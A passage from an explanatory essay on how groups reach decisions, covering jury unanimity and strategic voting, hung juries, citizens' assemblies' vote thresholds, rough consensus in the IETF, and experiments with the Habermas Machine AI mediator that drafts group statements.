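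It is hard to tell how much of the other dissenters' agreement was conformity. Waters and Hans note that some jurors may have taken the question to mean their opinion before deliberation. Jurors who went along were less certain of their first vote and found the decision harder, and over 40% of them changed their minds during deliberation. Some may have been persuaded that the evidence was stronger than they had thought, without becoming enthusiastic about the verdict.

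Others may have voted to apply a law they thought unjust. Dissenters rated the legally correct outcome as less fair than other jurors did. A juror who applies a law she thinks unjust has a reason for her vote besides the size of the majority. Asking what she would have done alone measures her preference, but researchers testing for private endorsement should also ask whether she accepts the verdict as a correct application of the law.

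In the Scottish study, 38% of jurors who personally disagreed with their jury's verdict were still confident that it was right, compared with 93% of those who agreed. Overall confidence was 87% under near-unanimity and 76% under simple majority. This difference is partly automatic, because a jury that needs more votes usually finishes with fewer members on the losing side. The higher confidence therefore doesn't prove that the verdicts were more accurate.

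### Voting against one's own doubts

The usual defence of unanimity is that a single doubtful juror can prevent a wrongful conviction. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that this safeguard can fail if jurors think about when their votes matter. In their model, jurors under a unanimity rule may vote to convict despite their own doubts, which can produce more wrongful convictions than a lower threshold would.

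Suppose the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of twelve jurors forms a private impression that is right 80% of the time, and each wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90%. They vote once, without discussion, and the defendant is acquitted unless the required number vote guilty.

Under unanimity, a juror whose impression is that the defendant is innocent can change the outcome only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If they are following their impressions, eleven impressions point to guilt and only hers points to innocence. Each impression of guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by four (0.8/0.2), and hers divides them by four, so the odds are 4¹⁰, or more than a million to one. She should therefore vote guilty, because her vote matters only in this situation.

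But if every juror reasoned this way and always voted guilty, the eleven votes would contain no information and her own doubt would matter again. The model settles in between, with doubtful jurors voting guilty some of the time. Call that probability σ. A juror then votes guilty with probability a if the defendant is guilty and b if he is innocent:

a = 0.8 + 0.2σ

b = 0.2 + 0.8σ

A doubtful juror is indifferent between the two votes when, given eleven other guilty votes and her own impression, the odds of guilt are exactly 9 to 1:

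(a/b)¹¹ × (0.2/0.8) = 9

This gives σ of about 0.58. The probability of twelve guilty votes is a¹² for a guilty defendant and b¹² for an innocent one.

| Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Each follows her own impression | 4 in a billion | 7% |
| 12 | Each considers when her vote matters | 0.7% | 35% |
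| 7 | Each considers when her vote matters | 0.4% | 98% |

With seven votes needed, a juror's vote decides the verdict when the others split six to five for guilty. If her impression is of innocence, the impressions are tied and the odds of guilt are even, so she votes not guilty. If it is of guilt, the odds are 16 to 1 and she votes guilty. Her best vote therefore matches her impression, and the jury's vote uses everyone's information well. In this example, requiring unanimity convicts more innocent people and frees far more guilty ones than requiring seven votes.

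Jurors, however, talk before they vote. Suppose the same twelve people compare their impressions honestly. Seven impressions of guilt against five of innocence give odds of guilt of 16 to 1, which is high enough for every juror to convict, while an even split is not enough for any of them. All twelve will therefore vote guilty whenever at least seven have an impression of guilt. Unanimity then gives the same results as a seven-vote rule, convicting 0.4% of innocent defendants and 98% of guilty ones.

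*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) develops this reply and adds that real juries usually need unanimity to acquit as well as to convict. If the other eleven jurors favour acquittal, a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt but votes guilty would therefore cause a mistrial, even though all twelve thought the defendant innocent. This gives her a reason to vote honestly that the original model lacks.

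Talking helps less if jurors have different standards of proof. A juror who would convict if 60% sure of guilt has a reason to hide her doubts from colleagues who want to be 95% sure. The reply therefore depends on jurors having similar standards as well as time to talk.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory with groups of three or six people making an abstract version of the jury's decision. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed the other way. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the model's prediction. This fits Goeree and Yariv's experiment, described earlier, in which discussion reduced the differences between voting rules. Feddersen and Pesendorfer identified a real incentive, but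 the evidence gives little reason to think it makes unanimity more dangerous for innocent defendants when juries deliberate.

### When a jury cannot agree

A jury that cannot reach the required number of votes is a hung jury. Munsterman, in *Hung Juries*, reports that 6.2% of felony juries hung in 30 large American city courts, ranging from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles. Federal criminal juries hung 2.5% of the time between 1980 and 1997. In England and Wales, where a jury can eventually return a verdict with ten votes, the rate is typically under 1%, according to the Scottish Government.

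The English rule probably prevents some deadlocks, but comparisons between places are weak evidence of how many. Pierce County's juries needed unanimity and hung less often than England's. According to the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Majority Verdicts* (2005), about 5% of juries failed to agree in Queensland between 1998 and 2001, when the state required unanimity, and 4% in Western Australia, which accepted ten votes out of twelve for most crimes. The strength of prosecutors' cases may explain more of the variation than the voting rule.

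The number of holdouts is a better guide to how many deadlocks a ten-vote rule would settle. Munsterman reports that 42% of hung juries in the four courts that Waters and Hans studied had only one or two jurors against the majority. A survey of jurors in New South Wales, Australia, found 43%. If jurors had voted the same way under a ten-vote rule, it would have settled fewer than half of these deadlocks. In the Australian survey, majorities on hung juries favoured conviction about twice as often as acquittal, so most of the additional verdicts would have been convictions.

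After a deadlock, the prosecution usually decides whether to seek a retrial or drop the case. A study of 182 hung trials in New South Wales found that courts listed 82% for retrial but held retrials in only 54%. The cases took an average of 7.3 more months to finish. Courts can also intervene. In the English case *R v Saaqib Chawdhury*, a jury acquitted one of three men on a charge and failed to agree about the other two. The trial judge halted a proposed retrial, and the prosecution asked the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal.

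#### Instructions to keep trying

Medieval English courts pressed divided juries to agree by withholding food and carting them around town. A modern judge may tell a deadlocked jury to keep trying. In the United States, the best-known instruction is the Allen charge, named after an 1896 Supreme Court case. It asks jurors in the minority to consider whether their doubt is reasonable, given that it hasn't persuaded so many equally honest and intelligent colleagues. This invites conformity because it presents the size of the majority as a reason to reconsider.

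Australian judges use a more balanced instruction. According to the NSW Law Reform Commission, the instruction encourages jurors to listen to one another but tells them to decide on their own view of the evidence if they honestly cannot agree. The judge must not press them to compromise or warn them about the inconvenience and expense of a deadlock.

Evidence on whether such instructions work is mixed. In experiments with mock jurors, Kassin, Smith and colleagues found that the Allen charge made people in the minority feel more pressure and led some to change their votes. In real trials, Munsterman's team detected no difference in deadlock between types of instruction. But their sample had only 46 hung juries, and most judges gave deadlocked juries no help, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect.

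The timing of the first vote may also matter. Members of hung juries reported voting earlier than members of juries that reached a verdict. An early vote could commit people to positions they then feel bound to defend, or an obviously divided jury might vote early to see where everyone stands. The association can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is a reason for caution about measuring agreement before members have discussed the evidence.

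#### A threshold that falls with time

English law deals with deadlock by lowering the number of votes needed after at least two hours of deliberation. The judge first tells the jury to seek a unanimous verdict and mentions that a majority verdict may become possible later. The delay gives a small minority time to persuade the others before they can reach a verdict without it. But ten jurors who agree can also wait, knowing that their votes will soon be enough. Impatient members in the committee models similarly shape the discussion before anyone votes.

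The minimum time a jury must deliberate before returning a majority verdict varies widely, with no obvious reason for any particular figure. In 2005, the Australian minimum for most crimes was two hours in Tasmania, three in Western Australia, four in South Australia and six in the Northern Territory and Victoria. A jury stuck at 10–2 after three hours could return a verdict in Tasmania but had to deliberate for another hour in South Australia. In Victoria, it could not return a verdict unless one of the two dissenters changed their vote, because the law allowed only one.

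The NSW Law Reform Commission considered this evidence and recommended that New South Wales keep requiring unanimous verdicts. It thought too few juries hung to justify a change and that clearer guidance to jurors would be a better response. The state nevertheless began to allow verdicts by eleven of twelve jurors in 2006.

### The researcher's own deadline

Courts usually give juries many hours or several days, while the typical mock-jury study in the review by Devine and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. A short limit makes deadlock look much more common than it is in real trials. In the Scottish experiment, 22% of the near-unanimity juries hung, compared with under 1% of juries in England and Wales, where the same ten votes out of twelve can be enough. Brunell and colleagues report that Ellsworth gave 18 mock juries an hour to deliberate and none reached a verdict.

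The Scottish Government attributes its high rate partly to the 90-minute limit and partly to the finely balanced evidence. The Oregon records support the first explanation. Brunell and colleagues found that the longer a jury had already deliberated, the more likely it was to reach a verdict in the next short interval. This suggests that a short limit stops many juries that would have reached a verdict with more time. The pattern may not hold for the longest deliberations, because the study excluded those of more than 500 minutes.

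This distortion biases the comparison between rules because it affects only the near-unanimity juries. A jury of 15 that needs a simple majority cannot hang on a choice between guilty and not guilty. The limit also makes the rule's effect on convictions uncertain. Five of the seven hung juries in the Scottish study had started with a majority for guilty. If all five had eventually convicted, near-unanimity would have produced six convictions, as many as simple majority did. If all five had acquitted, the gap would have stayed at six to one.

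Researchers could reduce the problem by letting juries continue, or by reporting the votes when time ran out. Otherwise, a jury that was at 11–4 and moving towards agreement counts as "hung", just like one that had been at 8–7 for an hour.

### Recent changes in the law

In 1972, the United States Supreme Court allowed states to accept non-unanimous verdicts in criminal trials, but only Louisiana and Oregon did so for felonies. The Court reversed itself in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), holding that the Constitution requires a unanimous jury to convict anyone of a serious crime in state court, as it already did in federal court.

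The decision left open what would happen to people already convicted by split juries. In *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), the Supreme Court held that federal courts need not reopen cases in which the ordinary appeals had ended, though states could still choose to reopen them. In 2022, Oregon's Supreme Court decided that the state's older split verdicts could not stand, while Louisiana's decided to leave them in place.

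Scotland's two-thirds rule, described earlier, is in force. In the Scottish Government's *Not proven jury reforms*, ministers explain that they raised the threshold to offset any rise in convictions caused by abolishing the "not proven" verdict. In the mock-jury study, 31% of jurors with only two verdicts available favoured guilty after deliberating, compared with 22% of those who also had "not proven".

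*Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), the part of Scotland's 2025 Act that contains the rule, also sets thresholds for juries that lose members during a trial. Conviction still takes ten votes on a jury of 14, but nine on a jury of 13 and eight on a jury of 12. Suppose that ten of fifteen jurors favour conviction, just enough to convict. If one of the ten falls ill and leaves, the vote becomes nine to five and the jury must acquit, although no one has changed their mind. If one of the other five leaves instead, the ten can still convict.

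The mock-jury study cannot show how the new threshold will work. Its juries of 15 needed either eight or thirteen votes, and those that needed thirteen could hang, which real Scottish juries still cannot do. As of June 2026, nobody had fully assessed the practical effects, according to an analysis of the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*. The Scottish Government planned to introduce measures at the start of 2026 to allow more detailed research into jury deliberations, which could eventually provide evidence from real trials.

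## Citizens' assemblies: fixed end dates, final votes and declared consensus

Organisers fix a citizens' assembly's dates in advance, so members who still disagree on the final day can't carry on until they agree. Disagreement that could hang a jury doesn't stop an assembly from delivering a report, because it makes many recommendations instead of returning one verdict and can drop the ones that divide it. The final procedure determines which recommendations it drops.

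### The calendar and the last drafts

According to DemocracyNext's *Impact Report 2025*, assemblies typically meet for at least five or six days over three to six months. The Cumbria Climate Assembly, in north-west England, met for about 30 hours in March and April 2025. Its members heard 23 speakers, wrote 11 principles for public engagement and voted on 16 recommendations. They had less than two hours of meeting time per recommendation, including time spent learning about the subject.

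The Dutch national climate assembly was much larger, with 175 people chosen by lot who met seven times between January and September 2025, according to its official report, Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat's *Advies*. Ministers had asked them how the country could eat, use goods and travel in ways that are better for the climate. By May they had drafted 30 recommendations, and the research firm CE Delft gave them quick estimates of the likely effects. Members then revised and combined the drafts, and in June, at their sixth meeting, they voted on 23 final recommendations.

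Bergsma, Odenhoven and Schep (2025) note in *Impactanalyse advies Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* that the final recommendations were partly new. CE Delft analysed them fully between late June and mid-August, after the vote, so members chose which to adopt without a full estimate of what the final versions would cost or achieve. The members also write that each of them worked on only part of the advice, so many had to vote on proposals that other people had discussed and drafted.

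*Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad*, the Dutch interior ministry's summary of early findings from an independent evaluation, reports that the time for organising the assembly seemed too limited and the question too broad. Members said they had put in many more hours than planned. This doesn't show that a later deadline would have changed any vote, and extra time has its own risks. In the laboratory experiment by Reshidi and colleagues, people accepted weaker evidence as a round went on.

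### Majority and supermajority votes

In Ireland, a recommendation can pass with a fairly narrow majority. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly on biodiversity loss calls for switch to more plant-based diet* (2023) reports that 60% of members voted to encourage the public to eat more plant-based food, and the recommendation went into the final report. Under a simple majority rule, attendance also affects how many votes a recommendation needs. The Irish Times' *Funding to residential drug treatment should increase as alternative to custody* (2023) reports that 85 of the 100 members of an assembly on drug use came to its last meeting, which approved 36 recommendations. If all 85 voted, 43 votes would be a majority, though fewer than half of the full assembly.

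Other assemblies require a supermajority for each recommendation. Some Australian panels use 80%, and the Dutch assembly set its own threshold at 75%. One Dutch proposal, which would have legally required supermarkets to sell gradually less animal protein, failed with 69% of the vote, while the Irish proposal on diet passed with 60%. These votes don't show that the Dutch assembly was more supportive of plant-based diets, because its proposal was a legal requirement and the Irish one was only encouragement. But swapping the thresholds would have reversed both results.

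The Dutch report gives the level of support for all 23 recommendations, so a reader can recount them under other thresholds.

| Support required | Number that pass | Recommendations lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | None |
| 60% | 22 | A "climate bonus" for every adult (56%) |
| 66% | 21 | A long-term vision for the country (60%) |
| 70% | 18 | Round tables on transport and food (66%), less and cleaner transport (69%), the shift to plant protein (69%) |
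| 75% | 13 | All ministers in one building (71%), a public information campaign (73%), an impact label (73%), water saving (73%), sharing goods (74%) |
| 80% | 13 | None |
| 90% | 4 | Nine recommendations with 80% to 88% |

The Australian threshold would have produced the same list as the Dutch one, because no recommendation scored between 74% and 80%. Lowering the threshold from 75% to 70% would have added five recommendations. At exactly two thirds, 20 recommendations would have passed instead of 21, because the recommendation on round tables received only 66%.

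Eighteen members left during the process. If the other 157 all voted, the proposal on sharing goods was two votes short. Drop-out could also have helped some recommendations to pass. If all 18 had stayed and voted no every time, five of the 13 adopted recommendations would have fallen below 75%. Such a unanimous no vote is unlikely, because most left for personal reasons such as illness or a death in the family, and only a few over the substance.

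Only assemblies that publish their votes allow this kind of check. The Civic Initiative (2025) in Northern Ireland published all the recommendation votes from its housing forum in an annex to its report.

#### What counted as a yes

The Dutch members voted standing in a circle, stepping forward or back to show whether they were for, against or somewhere in between. The charts in the report label the two sides "YAY+OKAY" and "NAY+NEE" (*nee* is Dutch for no). Bergkamp (2025), in *Nóg meer dwang en nóg meer overheid*, an opinion article hostile to the assembly, says that the yes figures include people who were undecided or cast blank votes. The labels do suggest that the yes share combines two answers, but "okay" may have meant "I can live with this", which can reasonably count as consent. The list of results gives only the combined figure, so readers cannot use it to work out which recommendations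 would have passed on enthusiastic support alone. Delphi researchers face the same choice when deciding whether to count both "agree" and "strongly agree".

Voting publicly also gives members a reason to go along with the majority, and the group applauded after each recommendation. Still, standing in a circle did not stop 44% from openly opposing the climate bonus.

#### Overlapping recommendations

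Members voted on each recommendation separately, and some of the results were hard to reconcile. The climate bonus recommendation, which would have taxed polluting luxury goods and services and shared the money equally among all adults, received the least support. Yet 83% backed a recommendation that Bergsma and colleagues describe as a levy on unsustainable clothes and electrical appliances, with the money returned to all adults each month. Members also gave 93% support to emissions trading for farms. The text of that recommendation includes a suggestion to return some of the revenue to citizens as a climate bonus, with a reference to the recommendation that failed.

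Members may have had good reasons to treat these proposals differently, since the failed one did not specify which goods and services it would tax. But a reader who learns only that the assembly "rejected a climate bonus" would misunderstand its views.

The threshold may also have favoured general goals over specific measures. A recommendation on healthy food for everyone passed with 83%. CE Delft took it to include a shift from animal to plant protein, but found it unclear how the government was supposed to achieve this. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the failed rule for supermarkets was one possible way.

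#### After the vote

The assembly kept the ten failed recommendations in its report as an invitation to further debate, but the threshold still affected how much attention they got. The Dutch government replied in detail to the 13 adopted recommendations in May 2026 and dealt with the others in a closing chapter. *Kennisactiviteiten voor debat over advies Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat en kabinetsreactie* (Klos, Kröger and Teunissen, 2026), a note by three members of parliament, divides the adopted recommendations into 82 parts, of which the cabinet accepted 41, rejected 23 and postponed a decision on 18. The tally excludes the recommendation on sharing goods, which may have missed the threshold by two votes.

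### Joint reports and confidential surveys

Some assemblies finish by writing a text together. The Danish Board of Technology developed the best-known version, the consensus conference, in the late 1980s. A panel of roughly 10 to 16 lay people prepares over two weekends and then questions experts in public. The panel writes its report on its own, often late into the last night, and reads it aloud the next day. Experts may correct factual errors but not the panel's opinions.

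This procedure has no numerical threshold. Members stop when they have a text they can all endorse, or by morning at the latest. They can record a disagreement openly or cover it with a vague phrase, and readers of the finished report may not be able to tell which they did. People who write well or cope with little sleep have an advantage they would not have in a ballot.

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, do not require participants to agree. Participants answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups with access to experts, and then answer the same questions again confidentially. The organisers report how opinions changed. If the ten residents in the opening example had taken part in one, the organisers would have reported that support for closing the street fell from seven to four. No participant can block the result, and nobody has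 to give way for the group to finish.

The drawback is that participants can only choose among answers that someone else has written. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, considers these polls valuable but says they only survey what people think and don't let them write proposals together, which he considers much harder. The ten residents might have agreed to close the street only at weekends, but a poll would not show this unless the organisers had thought to ask.

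Organisers can also combine procedures. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Interim report* (2024) contains both vote results and a statement from a citizens' jury of 30 people who discussed assisted dying in England.

### Testing a statement against a secret ballot

These cases also differ in country, subject and members, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of how they ended. Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010), in *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, varied the ending alone. In November 2006 they invited a random sample of 2,500 people in Finland to discuss whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. The 135 who came read the same kind of background material, questioned experts and deliberated in 12 small groups. Half the groups ended by holding a secret ballot and half by writing a common statement.

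Requiring members to agree on a text probably produces different results from holding a ballot, because they have to deal with each objection or find words that avoid it. If they expect a ballot, they can leave an objection unanswered as long as they have the votes. A common statement also requires near-unanimity, and in the Scottish mock juries that requirement moved individual opinions towards the majority.

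Twelve groups are too few to settle how the ending affects a group's conclusion. Suppose five of the six groups that wrote a statement had favoured the plant, and two of the six that voted. If the ending made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

The experiment provides more evidence about individuals. Grönlund, Setälä and Herne (2010), in *Deliberation and civic virtue*, used it to study political knowledge, trust and willingness to take collective action. These outcomes are relevant to deciding whether to hold an assembly, but they don't show whether the same people would have made a different recommendation under the other procedure. To find out, researchers would need to study many more groups and ask every member privately whether they endorsed the result.

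### When silence counts as assent

Many committees make decisions without voting or signing anything. The chair suggests that the group seems to agree, waits a moment and moves on. The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino calls this the rule of non-opposition, under which a proposal becomes the group's decision if nobody openly objects. The Council of the European Union and the World Trade Organization often decide this way.

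Non-opposition is a weaker condition than unanimity, though the two can look alike. In a unanimous jury, all twelve members voted for the verdict. Under non-opposition, a silent member may agree, may not care, or may disagree but think arguing would be futile. She has accepted the proposal as the group's decision, but she may not believe it is the right one.

Whoever makes the proposal gains most from this rule. MEDLab's *Lazy consensus*, which covers the version common in open-source software projects, notes that it empowers people to take the initiative. Senior members also gain, because others hesitate to contradict them. People who are absent, new or slow to speak lose out. A determined opponent has more power than under majority voting, since one spoken objection is enough to block a decision. Even members who expect to lose may like the rule, because they can let a proposal through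 without endorsing it or suffering a recorded defeat.

Some groups limit when silence counts as agreement. Wikipedia's page on silence and consensus treats a consensus based on silence as provisional, so it ends when an editor objects or changes the text. This suits an encyclopedia, where mistakes are easy to undo. In a working group at ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, one member accepted silence as approval for uncontentious matters but not for the substance of policy recommendations. Julf (2019) agreed, warning that some parties might find at the end that they could not support the supposed consensus.

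### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards for the internet, judges consensus by looking at objections instead of counting supporters. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains that under this principle, called rough consensus, the group must consider every objection seriously but doesn't have to satisfy the objector. The chair can declare rough consensus while someone still objects, if the chair judges that the group has answered the objection, or has understood it and decided that the problem is not worth fixing.

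One practical reason the IETF avoids votes is that it has participants but no formal members, so nobody could say what 75% of them would be. A count would also encourage people to recruit supporters who had taken no part in the discussion. To gauge opinion, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an idea. Resnick says a hum should start a discussion and almost never end one, partly because people may hum along with the crowd and the order of the questions can change the response.

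Resnick recommends asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead of whether everyone is happy with it, because the first question separates serious problems from preferences. The chair should then ask for reasons. Resnick calls it capitulation when objectors give up because they are tired, and the objection still needs an answer. He also rejects deals in which two sides each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, since the group then has two unsolved problems.

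The table applies three rules to a group of 105 people. The first and last cases follow Resnick's own examples.

| Situation | 75% vote | Non-opposition | Rough consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 support a design, and 5 raise a flaw that nobody addresses | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| The group answers the 5, who still object | Passes | Blocked | Can pass |
| The 5 get no answer and stop objecting | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
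| 5 experts support a design, and 100 newcomers repeat an objection that the group has already answered | Fails | Blocked | Can pass |

Rough consensus therefore protects a small minority with a good argument better than a supermajority rule does, without giving a stubborn minority a veto. It benefits people who can put an objection in terms the group recognises, and it benefits the chair, who decides what counts as an answer. Participants can appeal, but Resnick admits that an appeals body would find the last case in the table extremely hard to resolve, and that a group in that state might put the whole idea of rough consensus at risk.

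The rule also depends on the kind of question. Engineers can often test whether a design will overload a network, but if one of the ten residents objects that a street without cars would no longer feel like home, it is hard to see what would count as an answer. Environmental Psychology Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly* describes Goda Perlaviciute's proposal that citizens are experts on their own values. If Perlaviciute, who sat on the Dutch assembly's scientific board, is right, a chair has little authority to rule that such an objection has been dealt with. The chair can still check that the others heard it and gave their reasons for going ahead.

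### Agreeing about the disagreement

In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer suggest a different target: meta-consensus, or agreement about what is legitimately in dispute. They argue that people can reach it even when they disagree about what to do. The ten residents might accept that shopkeepers' incomes and children's safety both matter, while weighing them differently. They might also accept that two conflicting forecasts about trade are both credible, and agree on which options deserve consideration and how those options relate to one another.

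Agreement about how the options relate can make a later vote more reliable. Suppose three equally large groups of residents rank three options.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper group | Close the street | Close it at weekends | Keep it open |
| Family group | Close it at weekends | Keep it open | Close the street |
| Driver group | Keep it open | Close the street | Close it at weekends |

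Two of the three groups prefer full closure to weekend closure, two prefer weekend closure to an open street, and two prefer an open street to full closure, so each option loses to one of the others. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third option always wins.

Now suppose discussion persuades the drivers to see weekend closure as a halfway point between the extremes, and they make it their second choice. Weekend closure then beats each of the others by two groups to one. The three groups still have different first choices, but the chair can no longer determine the result by setting the order of votes.

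A meta-consensus doesn't produce a decision, so the group still needs a vote or some other procedure at the end. It also requires the group to separate legitimate positions from illegitimate ones, and people whose positions are ruled illegitimate may see this as one more way to exclude them. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe makes this objection to consensus in general, arguing that every consensus leaves someone out. Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus is less demanding than full agreement, but a majority could still use it to declare an unwelcome view illegitimate.

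Reber wants organisers to plan for disagreement as well as agreement. The possible results he lists include compromise, acceptance of difference and a clearer understanding of the conflict. He also asks whether participants regard the result as legitimate. This test leaves less for the organiser to decide, but participants would need to answer confidentially for it to work.

It is also unclear how an assembly would know when to stop. According to the Dutch interior ministry, most members of the climate assembly had gained more understanding for people with other opinions after the first four meetings. This is the closest measure of meta-consensus that the ministry reports, although members can understand people better without accepting their positions as legitimate. An assembly that used it as a stopping rule could have ended in April, before voting on any recommendations.

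## AI mediators that draft statements for a group

A lay panel at a consensus conference has to finish its report by morning. An AI mediator can write a new draft in seconds, so drafting time no longer limits how often a group revises its conclusions, and someone has to decide how many revisions are enough. The designers of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, chose one revision. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

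### From opinions to a group statement

Participants work in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to one another. Each first spends five minutes writing a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons.

One language model drafts statements for the group, and another, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank them. The system drafts 16 candidates at a time, uses the predictions to simulate an election, and keeps the winner. It repeats this to produce several statements. Participants rate and rank these themselves, and the winner becomes the group's initial statement.

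Participants then criticise the initial statement in private. The drafting model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the initial statement to write new candidates, and the system repeats both elections. The process ends after participants say whether they prefer the initial statement or the revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

Participants can choose only among drafts that have already won a simulated election, which is based on predictions of how each participant would rank them. In their later paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. A draft that such a person would have liked may therefore be eliminated before any participant sees it.

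### Counting the rankings

Both the simulated and real elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose seven residents rank three draft statements about their main street.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A, so every statement loses to one of the others. The Schulze method resolves this by also counting indirect wins. A beats B and B beats C, which gives A a chain of wins to C. A chain's strength is the number of votes in its narrowest win, which here is five. C's direct win over A has only four votes, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and therefore wins, because its direct win over B has five votes while B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of four.

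The Schulze method suits a system that writes many similar drafts, because near-duplicates don't split the vote. Suppose four of seven residents want to close the street at weekends, but the model has worded that proposal in two ways and two residents prefer each wording. The other three want the street open. If only first choices counted, the open street would win with three votes, against two for each wording of the closure. The Schulze method compares options in pairs, and each wording beats the open street by four votes to three.

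Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Tessler and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because a system that adds up strengths of preference rewards participants who exaggerate. But a ranking can't show that one resident finds the winning statement intolerable, which only the separate endorsement ratings could reveal.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues first compared the system with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, one person wrote statements for the other members and could earn a bonus if the group preferred them. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators' statements were shorter, and length affected the ratings, but the AI's statements still received more endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators did not receive critiques, so the comparison covers only first drafts.

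Another 1,692 people went through the full process in three experiments. The researchers measured agreement within each group by subtracting the minority's share from the majority's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and unanimity scores 100.

| Experiment | Participants' choices favouring the revised statement | Average change in group agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | +8.6 points |
| 2 | 64% | +9.3 points |
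| 3 | 66% | +5.9 points |

In the first experiment, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

People might prefer a revised statement simply because they have put more work into it. To test this, the researchers had 245 other participants write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher, which is good evidence that one round of critiques is better than none.

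The fall in division seems to depend on mediation, because agreement did not change when 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement. However, the experiment did not include groups that talked face to face. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

Participants gave their opinions and ratings privately, which should reduce conformity. Tessler and colleagues report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. In two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. This is more evidence of private endorsement than most juries or assemblies provide.

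The researchers also ran an online assembly on nine questions with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Both proposals would have failed a majority vote before mediation and passed one afterwards. Views on Brexit did not change.

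None of these experiments shows how much of the convergence came from the critiques, because participants gave their positions before the first question and after the last, but not between the initial and revised statements.

### What another round might do

The finding most relevant to stopping is that minority opinions had more influence on the revised statements than on the initial ones. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would put each statement where it was. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

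On a scale where the minority's opinions are at 0 and the majority's are at 100, the initial statement is at 71 and the revised one is at 64. The researchers suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority then critiques it, and the revision responds to those critiques.

An organiser who wants to give every member equal weight therefore has reason to stop at the initial statement, while one who wants the text the group prefers has reason to continue to the revision. The revision's extra weight for the minority need not be unfair, because members who are happy with a draft have little reason to criticise it and may lose little when it changes to answer the others' objections. Rough consensus in the IETF also gives more attention to objections than to the number of supporters.

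In a second round of critiques, the majority might object to a draft that now leans away from them and pull the next one back towards 71, or the minority might win further concessions and move it below 64. If members had only small complaints about wording left, the position would stay roughly where it was. The researchers argue that participants' preference for the revised statements suggests that the system is finding common ground instead of swinging between the two sides. That preference supports the first revision, but the experiment ended there and does not show what a second would have done. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to different numbers of rounds and collecting private ratings after each one.

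If the process ends after a fixed number of rounds, nobody can criticise the last revision. A participant who rejects a new claim in it can only vote for another draft. Participants who know that critiques change the text may also exaggerate their objections in the final round, when the others can no longer respond. Tessler and colleagues note that the system relies on people being sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use.

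### Searching for a wording that passes

When a mediator chooses statements for their likely approval, approval becomes weaker evidence that the group agreed in the first place. If each wording has probability p of winning everyone's approval, and the wordings succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of n wordings would win it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a group with a shared view would approve 60% of the wordings a mediator might write, and a divided group would approve 5%. An observer who doesn't know which kind of group the mediator is working with starts by treating the two as equally likely.

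| | One wording | Best of 16 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a group with a shared view approves | 60% | Over 99% |
| Chance that a divided group approves | 5% | 56% |
| Chance that an approving group has a shared view | 92% | 64% |

Approval is strong evidence of a shared view when the mediator generates only one wording, but when it picks the best of 16, approval is only slightly better evidence than the observer's initial guess. The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that the mediator can always identify a wording that will pass and ignores how much real drafts resemble one another. However, a designer can also generate far more than 16 wordings.

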